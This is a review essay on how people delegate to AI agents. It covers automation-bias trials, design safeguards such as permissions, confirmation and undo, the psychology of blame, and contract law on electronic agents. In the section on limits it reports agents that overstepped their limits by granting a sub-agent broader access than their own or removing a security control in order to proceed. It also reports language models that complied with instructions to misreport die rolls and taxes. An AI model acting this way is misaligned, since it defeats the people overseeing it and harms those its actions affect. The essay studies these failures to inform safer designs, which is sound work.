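Before today's agents existed, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) proposed in *AI Knowledge* that delegation could be improved by teaching people more about AI. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that AI-literate users align what they delegate with their own assessments. This improves delegation only if those assessments are sound.

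*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is less encouraging. Participants could hand decisions to an AI system in tasks on grammar, travel and images. They delegated more if they believed the system was accurate or trusted automation in general, but their AI literacy had no reliable effect. That result concerns how much people delegated, not how well they chose. Literacy could also matter indirectly, by making people's beliefs about accuracy more realistic.

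*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of several randomised trials from medicine. In it, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

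Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. But the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or twice as many.

A more favourable result has the same limitation. LUMS, a Pakistani university, reports a trial of 58 physicians in which those using GPT-4o scored 71 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 per cent for those using conventional resources. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), which appears to be the trial's registration, specifies at least ten hours of training for every doctor. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, apparently a preprint about the trial, gives the number of physicians as 60 and describes the benefit of such training as unknown.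 Since the groups differed only in access to the model, the trial does not show how much the training helped.

Comparisons between trials weakly suggest that training matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning in an earlier experiment, and suggests that AI support may help more when users are also trained in AI literacy. Differences in the doctors, models and cases could also explain why one trial found a large benefit and another did not.

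In a further trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases, using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Adding this information to the interface therefore helped physicians who already had AI training, though the interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. The traffic light could also mislead users if the models behind it made the same mistake.

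Years of professional experience only partly protect people against wrong suggestions that are presented confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, giving them suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

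| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at routine results could not have told who was able to catch an error.

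People may be poor judges of their own ability to find AI mistakes. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy assessed their own performance less accurately, and a second study with 452 people replicated the findings. This correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it suggests that a course should test whether people can find mistakes rather than ask how confident they feel.

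None of these experiments tests whether training helps people delegate to AI agents. The physicians and radiologists could reject advice before it affected a patient, whereas a delegator may discover a mistake only after the agent has acted. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to training or no training, and to a standard or a redesigned agent, then count the harmful actions that took effect. Researchers could then see whether training still helps with the redesigned agent.

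### Limits and previews before the agent acts

Scoped permissions restrict which files, tools and services an agent can use. If the group leader's software denies the agent access to the manuscript folder, the agent cannot open it, even if it is told to or misunderstands an instruction. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu lists spending limits, domain restrictions and revocable permissions as signs that a delegation is properly limited. He thinks broad acceptance of a platform's terms is not enough, because users must be able to decide which activities they delegate and change their minds later.

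Permissions cannot prevent harm that an agent does with access it needs, such as the repeated refusals to one student. Limits can also fail when an agent passes work to another agent. Mittal and colleagues catalogue failures that include an agent giving a sub-agent broader access than its own, and an agent removing a security control in order to proceed. The system therefore has to enforce limits where agents cannot change them, and apply them to every agent in the chain.

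Users may also choose weak limits. In Yan's experiment, people mostly selected "ask" rather than "never", which left them with a series of decisions instead of a fixed limit. This result doesn't show how much damage strict permissions prevent.

Mittal and colleagues propose interfaces that show how an agent has interpreted a task before it acts, and flag where that interpretation departs from the user's expectations. If a task is consequential or vague, the agent could do a dry run, previewing the whole workflow without carrying it out. A dry run could show the group leader which meetings the agent would refuse, and she might notice the student's name before any refusal went out.

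However, a plan is only a prediction, and the agent may change course when it reads a new message. Yet Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Seeing the plan first can also make the user more likely to agree with it (anchoring), so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that she record her own view beforehand. The group leader could write down which five requests she would accept this week and compare her list with the agent's. This takes time, so it suits a first trial or an important decision better than daily use.

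Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its permission requests, but those rates do not measure how many harmful actions the rejections prevent.

### Confirmation while the agent works

A confirmation rule makes the software pause before actions such as sending, paying or deleting, which gives the user a last chance to prevent harm she could not reverse. It works best if the software, rather than the model, detects these actions, because the model may be wrong about when to pause.

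Asking users to confirm actions has worked poorly when measured, with most of Anthropic's testers approving a plainly dangerous command. Confirmation can still help if requests are rare and the user can understand what she is approving. For example, "Send your group's unpublished manuscript to someone outside the university?" is a better question than "Send the file draft_v7.pdf?"

Mitchell and colleagues propose several other ways to make confirmation more useful:

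- The software could offer alternatives, such as sending only the abstract, so that the user has to choose rather than just accept or reject.
- It could ask her what assumption her approval rests on when the stakes are high.
- It could check mechanical matters itself, such as whether an address is on an approved list.
- It could group related actions so that she reviews them together.

Grouping the messages could expose a pattern such as the student's refusals, but the group leader can stop the messages only if the software holds them until the review.

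Mittal and colleagues would go further and reduce the number of individual approvals. They propose organising actions by goals and sub-goals during execution and alerting the user when the terms of the delegation change. The group leader might receive an alert that the agent now treats short-notice requests as low priority. She could then correct that rule once rather than reverse its effects message by message. Detecting such changes is difficult. If a model writes the alert, it may misdescribe the rule or miss it, and a pattern may develop without any explicit rule.

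Dhanorkar and Passi point out that designers of such aids have to balance the user's understanding of the system against her workload. An alert that explains everything may take as long to read as the messages it replaces.

### Undo and readable records

Undo lets a user reverse mistakes she notices late. Software can keep earlier versions of files, move deleted items to a recoverable folder, or delay outgoing mail. At thirty messages an hour, a ten-minute delay would leave about five waiting at a time, few enough for the group leader to glance at.

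Undo works poorly when information has been shared or time has been lost. She can delete a stray manuscript from a shared folder, but anyone who has read it will still know what it said. If the agent gave the student's slot to a journalist, she has to cancel the journalist's meeting to restore the student's. After an agent exceeded its task, one of Mittal and colleagues' participants compared the files before and after, discarded every change and redid the work by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. Discarding the changes restored the files but did not recover the time spent, and a user who considers such failures trivial may not fix what caused them.

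A record should let users compare what the agent did with what they asked for. Ordinary logs list events in order, and Mittal and colleagues consider them cumbersome because users must work out which event served which part of the task. They propose showing users evidence from the system itself after execution, such as screenshots or short video replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own report. Mateescu similarly wants users to be able to reconstruct what was done, why, and under what authority, without needing to understand how the model works internally.

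For the mail agent, a useful record might place the instruction "students come first" above a count of each student's requests, meetings and refusals. A screenshot would be less useful, because the group leader needs to know whether a refusal was right, not just that the agent sent it. Even a well-organised record can miss a harm that no instruction mentions, such as Daniel's discovery of the complaint in the shared calendar, so checking has to include some of the raw material, preferably with help from the people affected.

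Mittal and colleagues present their three proposals as recommendations and do not test them. Mitchell and colleagues likewise list measures to build and evaluate. Both groups' arguments justify trying these designs but do not establish how many harms each would prevent.

### Autonomy in stages

A middle option is to give an agent more autonomy in stages, as its user shows they can check its work. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* recommends this for students. The approach combines training with design, because the software enforces each stage while the group leader learns what goes wrong.

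Her confidence would be a poor test of whether she is ready for the next stage. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of learners who can delegate their practice to AI, cites work by Fügener and colleagues, who found that people misjudge what they know and so delegate knowledge work poorly.

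Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. The software could mix a few false refusals into the group leader's drafts and record how many she finds. Someone who catches only 74 per cent of such errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. To rule out a catch rate below 90 per cent with the same confidence, she would have to catch 29 in a row. Even that would show only that she can find errors like the planted ones.

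Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well without getting better at oversight. An administrator who misses a planted error may need a break or a smaller workload, but her employer may find it cheaper to record the miss as her failure.

The right stage of autonomy also depends on the task. A user who can spot a bad reply may be unable to spot a bad contract, so success with replies should not give the agent more autonomy over contracts. Some actions may never be suitable for full autonomy, however good the user is at checking, because she could check them only after any harm was done. After a model update, the agent should return to an earlier stage until she has tested it again.

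The deeper difficulty is that the group leader gets less practice as the agent succeeds and gains autonomy. She handles fewer messages herself, so the test she passed in March may no longer reflect her ability in December.

### Losing the judgement that oversight needs

Mitchell and colleagues summarise this worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research that links extended use of automation to weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. Some of this evidence is indirect. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and a difference in brain activity during a task does not prove that anyone has lost an ability. Mateescu cites Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools handed more of their thinking to the tools and scored lower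 on critical thinking. However, people who think less critically may use the tools more.

The evidence on learning is mixed, and how people use AI tools seems to matter as much as whether they have them. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two thirds of which reported that over-reliance led to superficial learning. It also describes research in which beginners with access to AI code generators finished faster, and not all of them learned less. Some used the generated code to understand the problem, while others came to depend on it and later did worse without help.

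A critic could argue that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. That difference weakens the comparison but does not show that people cannot adapt. Mateescu describes a more reassuring example, Calendar.help, a 2017 system that arranged meetings by e-mail. Its users generally stayed involved in the scheduling because the task was narrow, they could see what the system was doing, and they could correct it at any time.

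Losing a skill does not always matter. Yao notes that most people no longer grind grain or navigate by the stars. He uses the term "capacity dissolution" only for the loss of practices that let people explain, challenge or repair delegated work. The group leader can safely forget how to find a free hour in six calendars. Losing track of which students are struggling would be more serious, and she used to learn that from the messages the agent now answers. Her correspondence might look better than ever in the meantime. Yao argues that such losses accumulate because each successful delegation can remove another chance to learn how to govern delegation. His argument is conceptual, and he does not estimate how fast this happens.

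One remedy is for users to keep doing some of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. If the group leader answered her own mail one day in five, she would give up about a fifth of the time the agent saves her, but she would see what her students were asking for and could compare her decisions with the agent's. If she instead answered all her students herself and left room bookings to the agent, she could save more time and would preserve the judgement she most needs.

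Not everyone has to keep every skill. Yao thinks a society can rely on specialists as long as the people affected can still obtain reasons and remedies. A university could employ someone to inspect how its mail agents treat students, and give that person access to the records and the authority to change the settings. This would protect students better than asking every professor to become an expert, provided the inspector still knows enough about supervision to recognise when a student is no longer receiving it.

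## How people assign and feel responsibility when AI acts

Checking an agent's work takes effort, and people are more likely to do it if they think they will have to answer for the result. Psychologists have begun to test whether people who delegate accept responsibility and whether others hold them responsible. These questions require observation, unlike the philosophical question of whether delegators ought to accept responsibility. Most of the experiments use imagined cases or simple decision aids, not agents that act for hours with access to somebody's accounts.

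### Who gets the blame for a bad loan

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to judge mistakes at an imaginary bank. Participants read that a team of two, either two employees or an employee and an AI system, had processed loan applications and that an internal investigation had found the team at fault. Nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all one particular employee's). In some versions, the participant imagined being that employee.

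| Study | Participants | Mistake | Whom participants judged | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 |
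| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |

The employee received 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI system. (Nyilasy and colleagues also give the last score for the falsified information as 64.6, which would make that difference 13 points.) The effect appeared for both serious and trivial mistakes, and whether participants judged themselves or someone else.

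Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. They think people see an AI system as working within limits set by others, and therefore see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In Study 2, participants also rated how much autonomy each team member had, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the two kinds of team differed on average. The results did not support two other explanations: working with an AI system did not make participants feel that their own worth was under threat, and their opinion of the system's mental abilities did not predict how they divided responsibility.

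The evidence for autonomy comes from Study 2 alone. Participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so they may have chosen ratings to match their earlier answers. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. The main effect is more secure because it appeared in all four studies.

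In Study 1, people with an AI teammate gave themselves an average of 47.8 out of 100 points for responsibility and put slightly more than half on the software, so the phrase "taking the blame" overstates the effect. Their answers also varied more than those of people with a human teammate, so there was considerable disagreement behind the average.

The slider let participants divide responsibility only between the human and the AI, although the bank had created the team and some company had built the system. A participant who mainly blamed the developer could only approximate this by moving the slider towards the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split correct because nothing in the story incriminated either team member. That is right for two employees, but if software cannot be responsible for anything, a careful participant might have given the human all 100 points or rejected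 the question. The additional points are therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### Adding other parties to the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that introducing a developer into the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The user's ratings fell most clearly when the AI had a medium degree of agency. Participants apparently divided responsibility among the humans in the story, contrary to Nozick's view that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The group leader could therefore expect less blame from the few students who think about the company behind the agent.

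Studies conflict on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes two experiments. In one, people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In the other, they judged the crash more harshly if automation had caused it. How independent the machine seems may explain some of the conflict. According to *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, Furlough and colleagues found that people blame humans first and robots next, but blame a robot more if they have read that it is autonomous.

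An AI's autonomy also affects how responsible people hold the humans around it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a survey in which participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other parties associated with the system more responsible when the AI was fully autonomous. A user who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to describe her agent as more independent than it is. Saying "It decided that by itself" may help her avoid blame even if she wrote the instruction that led to the decision.

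Observers sometimes blame people who lack control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* concerns crashes that the driver could not reasonably have avoided. Participants rated the driver, the car and the manufacturer on separate 100-point scales, so they could blame one without excusing the others, and they still blamed the driver. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same injustice in organisations.

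People also separate blame from payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. The study itself compares how jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to the AI and when they can't, which the bank experiments did not do.

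### One option or several

Whether people feel responsible depends partly on whether they had a choice. In a preregistered experiment, *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. When the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

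Participants who had only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Those with one action also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Participants seem to have judged themselves by roughly the same conditions of knowledge and control that philosophers set for blame.

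Another possible explanation is that the other groups felt more responsible because they had caused more crashes. In the first nine rounds, the single remaining action was always the right one, so people in that group had little opportunity to crash the drone, while the other groups made more wrong choices. It is also unclear whether people with one option shifted responsibility to the developer or the AI. Ratings of the developer stayed the same. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI did not change either, but they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

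An agent's request for permission resembles the single-option condition, since the user can only accept or refuse the proposed action. Participants in the drone experiment refused less than 2 per cent of the time, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The comparison is imperfect, because refusing to send an e-mail does prevent a leak. If it holds, a junior administrator who approves 240 items a day may feel little responsibility for any of them, while her employer treats each approval as proof that she accepted responsibility.

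A designer could restore the feeling just by adding a second button, but Faas and colleagues warn about such "pseudo-choices". For example, a mail program might offer to send a manuscript now or in five minutes. A user who picked one might well feel that she had made the decision, although neither option would protect her co-authors. The last round of the experiment was somewhat similar, because every action led to a crash and even the participants with six options could not have prevented it.

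### Cheating at one remove

Some delegators may want less responsibility for what an agent does. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to delegate the reporting to a simple program.

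| Method | What the participant had to do | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | State which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The percentages were nearly the same in a study of 597 people who had no choice about delegating and a study of 801 people in which about half of those who could delegate did.

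Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, or of being seen that way. Somebody who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has explicitly told the program to lie, while somebody who turns a dial towards profit has asked only for a good result. If the program lies to get it, she can tell herself, and later others, that she never asked for that. Outside the laboratory, a man might tell an AI agent to sell his car "for as much as you can get". If the agent conceals an old accident from the buyer, he can sincerely say that he never mentioned the accident.

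This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The methods also differed in how much work dishonesty took, since participants who cheated without delegating had to lie several times, while those with the dial had to move it only once. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, about 14 per cent would have counted as honest, close to the observed 15 per cent. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead, but careless settings would have raised those too. Honesty also fell by about 20 points when participants had to write explicit rules, a drop that the researchers had not expected and that vagueness cannot explain. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

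People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as the dial. In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. Participants classified a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more than they asked the human to. In a similar test with tax declarations, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human 85.0 per cent. In these studies, the method of giving instructions therefore affected cheating much more than whether a machine or a human received them.

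Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed about 60 per cent in the tax test and 95 per cent in the die test. These were models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance most. A human assistant who refuses also makes his employer notice what she has asked for, and a delegator loses that warning when an agent complies without comment.

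Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that people who set up an agent in advance commit to contributing and are less tempted to hold back as the game goes on. In the die test, by contrast, cheating was the only way to earn more.

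### Blaming the machine afterwards

People may also shift blame to an agent after harm has occurred. *Hiding Behind Machines* notes that people have long delegated partly to avoid blame, but that evidence was lacking on whether artificial agents strengthen or weaken this motive. It also points out the opposite danger, that operators become scapegoats for technical failures. Both can happen in the same organisation. For example, a university could blame the agent when responding to a student and blame the administrator when looking for someone to discipline.

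The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for placing responsibility for ethical decisions on outside parties, often algorithms. It goes further than the excuse of Nissenbaum's clerk, who blamed the computer but admitted that there had been a mistake. A landlord who tells a rejected applicant that "the software handles applications" implies that he had no decision to make, although he decided to let software choose his tenants. Companies can do the same by attributing a biased result to "the algorithm", as if nobody had built it or chosen to use it.

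People feel less responsible when they share a task, often without noticing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of software that helps select job applicants, notes that it also happens when people share a task with an automatic system. It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone feels less responsible in this way or is looking for an excuse. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh told it to respond without asking, and could later deny having read the attack. The operator may have set this up to have an excuse, or may simply have stopped paying attention.

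### Measuring how much the human contributes

Feelings and opinions about responsibility would be easier to judge if there were an independent measure of what the human did. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one. They measure the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that the human alone contributes. For a system that makes recommendations while the human takes the final decision, the formula is:

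Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the human's decision, Y is the system's recommendation, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once we know the recommendation. The human's share is 0 if we can always predict her decision from the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help us predict it at all.

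One can calculate the numerator as H(X, Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the pair minus the uncertainty about the recommendation. (In a later paper, Douer and Meyer print H(X) in place of H(Y) here, but that is a slip.)

Suppose the mail agent recommends accepting half of all meeting requests and refusing the other half, and that the group leader overrides 5 per cent of each kind. Her final decisions are then also evenly split, so H(X) = 1 bit. For any given recommendation, there is a 5 per cent chance that she will do the opposite:

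H(X | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286

Her share is 0.286 / 1, or about 0.29. Overriding just one recommendation in 20 makes her 29 per cent responsible because entropy rises steeply near certainty, so even occasional overrides make her decisions noticeably harder to predict. If she overrode 1 per cent, her share would be 0.08, and if she overrode 20 per cent, it would be 0.72. Her share also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the agent recommended refusal nine times out of ten, the same 5 per cent of overrides would give her a share of 0.49.

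The measure has some strange consequences. A group leader who always did the opposite of what the agent recommended would score 0, because the recommendation would predict her decisions perfectly. She would also score 0 if she studied every request carefully and agreed with the agent each time, but accidentally clicking the wrong button in 5 per cent of those cases would raise her score to 0.29. Douer and Meyer avoid some of these cases by assuming a rational user who knows how good the system is, and they intend the measure as an average over many decisions, not as a judgment of any single one.

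They also state that it covers only causal responsibility, which they distinguish from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. Even a delegator's causal responsibility is only partly measured. When applied to the group leader's decisions on individual requests, the measure leaves out her choice of the agent and the instructions she wrote, which may have influenced the results more than all her overrides.

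### What people contribute and what they feel

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the measure on 60 students who acted as quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether it represented an intact or a defective item. A red or green signal showed an automatic system's conclusion. For half of the students, the two kinds of rectangle were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 69 per cent correctly.

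| Student's task | System | Human share predicted for an ideal user | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row. Students with the hard task should nearly always have followed the better system, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. They would have done better by following its signal every time. In a second experiment, with 30 students, the measured share under the same conditions was 43 per cent. More human involvement therefore does not always improve results, since much of these students' contribution was error.

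After working with each system, the students rated how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer used these answers to measure how responsible the students felt. Across six experimental conditions, average felt responsibility closely followed the measured shares (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match). A comparison of only six averages does not show that any particular student judged her own share correctly. A further analysis suggested that the students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good the system seemed than on what they had actually contributed. They rated the responsibility of another person in the same position much as they rated their own.

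This could mislead people who use AI agents. In the experiment, students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they had good information about the system's quality. Someone who delegates to an agent often has only the agent's own polished report. If the agent seems better than it is, she may feel that she had little to do with the result, even when a gap in her instructions caused a problem.

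Felt responsibility in this study also meant a sense of having contributed, not guilt or a willingness to answer for the outcome. The group leader could truthfully say that the agent did nearly all the work and still accept that she owes the student an explanation.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments seem to contradict each other because the researchers compared different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a machine teammate with a human one, and found that an AI teammate made people assign more responsibility to the human. Faas and colleagues compared drone overseers who had more or less choice with the same machine, and found that they could feel less responsible when an AI system narrowed their options. Köbis and colleagues compared ways of giving instructions to a machine, and found that people cheated far more when they could set a goal for it, but they recorded what people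 asked for before anybody could blame them.

Most of the results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have had a choice. The bank employee seemed freer than the software, and the overseer with one option seemed to have no choice. With the goal dial, a participant could let the program decide whether to lie. But no experiment has tested this idea in all three settings, and the idea does not explain why people blame drivers for crashes they could not avoid.

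Delegators may feel less responsible as agents make more of the decisions, and observers may start to excuse them. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found could reverse when people believe an AI system has broad delegated authority. They did not test such a system, and they recorded what people said rather than whether people apologised, compensated anyone or reported the error. A better study would follow people who use agents for their own work and record what they do after something goes wrong.

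### Why these findings do not settle who should answer

Even a perfect study of this kind would only describe what people think and do, and people can be wrong about responsibility. Observers' judgments also change with details unrelated to the user's conduct. If their ratings determined who was responsible, the group leader would be less responsible whenever somebody mentioned the agent's developer, even though she had written the same instructions and checked them just as rarely.

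Her own feelings are no better guide. Williams's lorry driver feels terrible about a death that was not his fault, while a careless delegator may feel nothing because her agent seemed so capable. Measuring her contribution does not help much either, because her share would be 0 whether she had read every refusal and agreed with it or approved them all unread. In the second case, the low score is a sign that she neglected her duty, so it cannot excuse her.

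The findings bear on philosophers' predictions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci feared that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and the die experiments give that fear some support. Kiener expects answering to others to encourage care, but none of these experiments tested that. Danaher worried about scapegoats, and the blame placed on drivers for unavoidable crashes suggests that users of machines can become scapegoats too.

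## How law keeps a person or company answerable

A court has to decide the case in front of it, even if philosophers disagree about who is to blame. Legal systems do this partly by asking narrower questions, such as whose contract it is, whether somebody failed to take reasonable care, or whether a product was defective. They can then hold a party answerable without finding that anyone deserves blame, though this leaves some delegators exposed to liability and some victims without a remedy.

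### Whose act it is

In the United States, the basic rule on automated dealings comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. The drafters treated such a program as a tool, so if a company's computer detects that stock is low and sends a purchase order, the order is the company's act, just as if an employee had typed it.

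A contract normally requires an intention to make one, but perhaps nobody at the company knew about the order. The drafters answered that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, for example, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So if the group leader's mail agent accepts a hotel's offer of 20 rooms for a workshop, she cannot escape the booking just because she never saw the e-mail.

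The act's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they thought AI might one day allow programs to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court could extend the definition to autonomous programs and reach the same result, or it could decide that a program that makes its own choices is more than a tool. The act's purpose favours extending the definition, because sellers could hardly rely on automated orders if a buyer could withdraw one by calling her software autonomous.

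The act also covers mistakes, but it gives delegators little help. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated site can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. This right covers only human errors. If her own agent orders 1,000, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws classes that as a system error. She must then rely on a security procedure that both sides had agreed to use, or on the general law of mistake. A person who does her own shopping may therefore have a clearer right to cancel than one who delegates it.

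The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. It too has no force until a legislature enacts it. Article 7 attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) lists factors that help identify the person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person does not have to know about the system's individual steps, and a court does not have to establish what they were thinking.

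Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. Suppose the group leader's agent is looking for a €400 meeting room and agrees to pay €40,000. The hotel could probably not enforce the price, because any hotelier would suspect an error. If the agent agreed to pay €480, the hotel could hold her to it even if the price surprised her, because the hotel would have no reason to think it was wrong. UNCITRAL made the article optional because existing contract law may already deal with these cases, and a separate rule might interfere with it.

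UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines the consequences. The model law also leaves open whether the user has a claim against the system's supplier. The European Law Institute expects legislation to take time, and its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* offers businesses terms to use in their contracts meanwhile. Private individuals who delegate to AI can seldom negotiate such terms.

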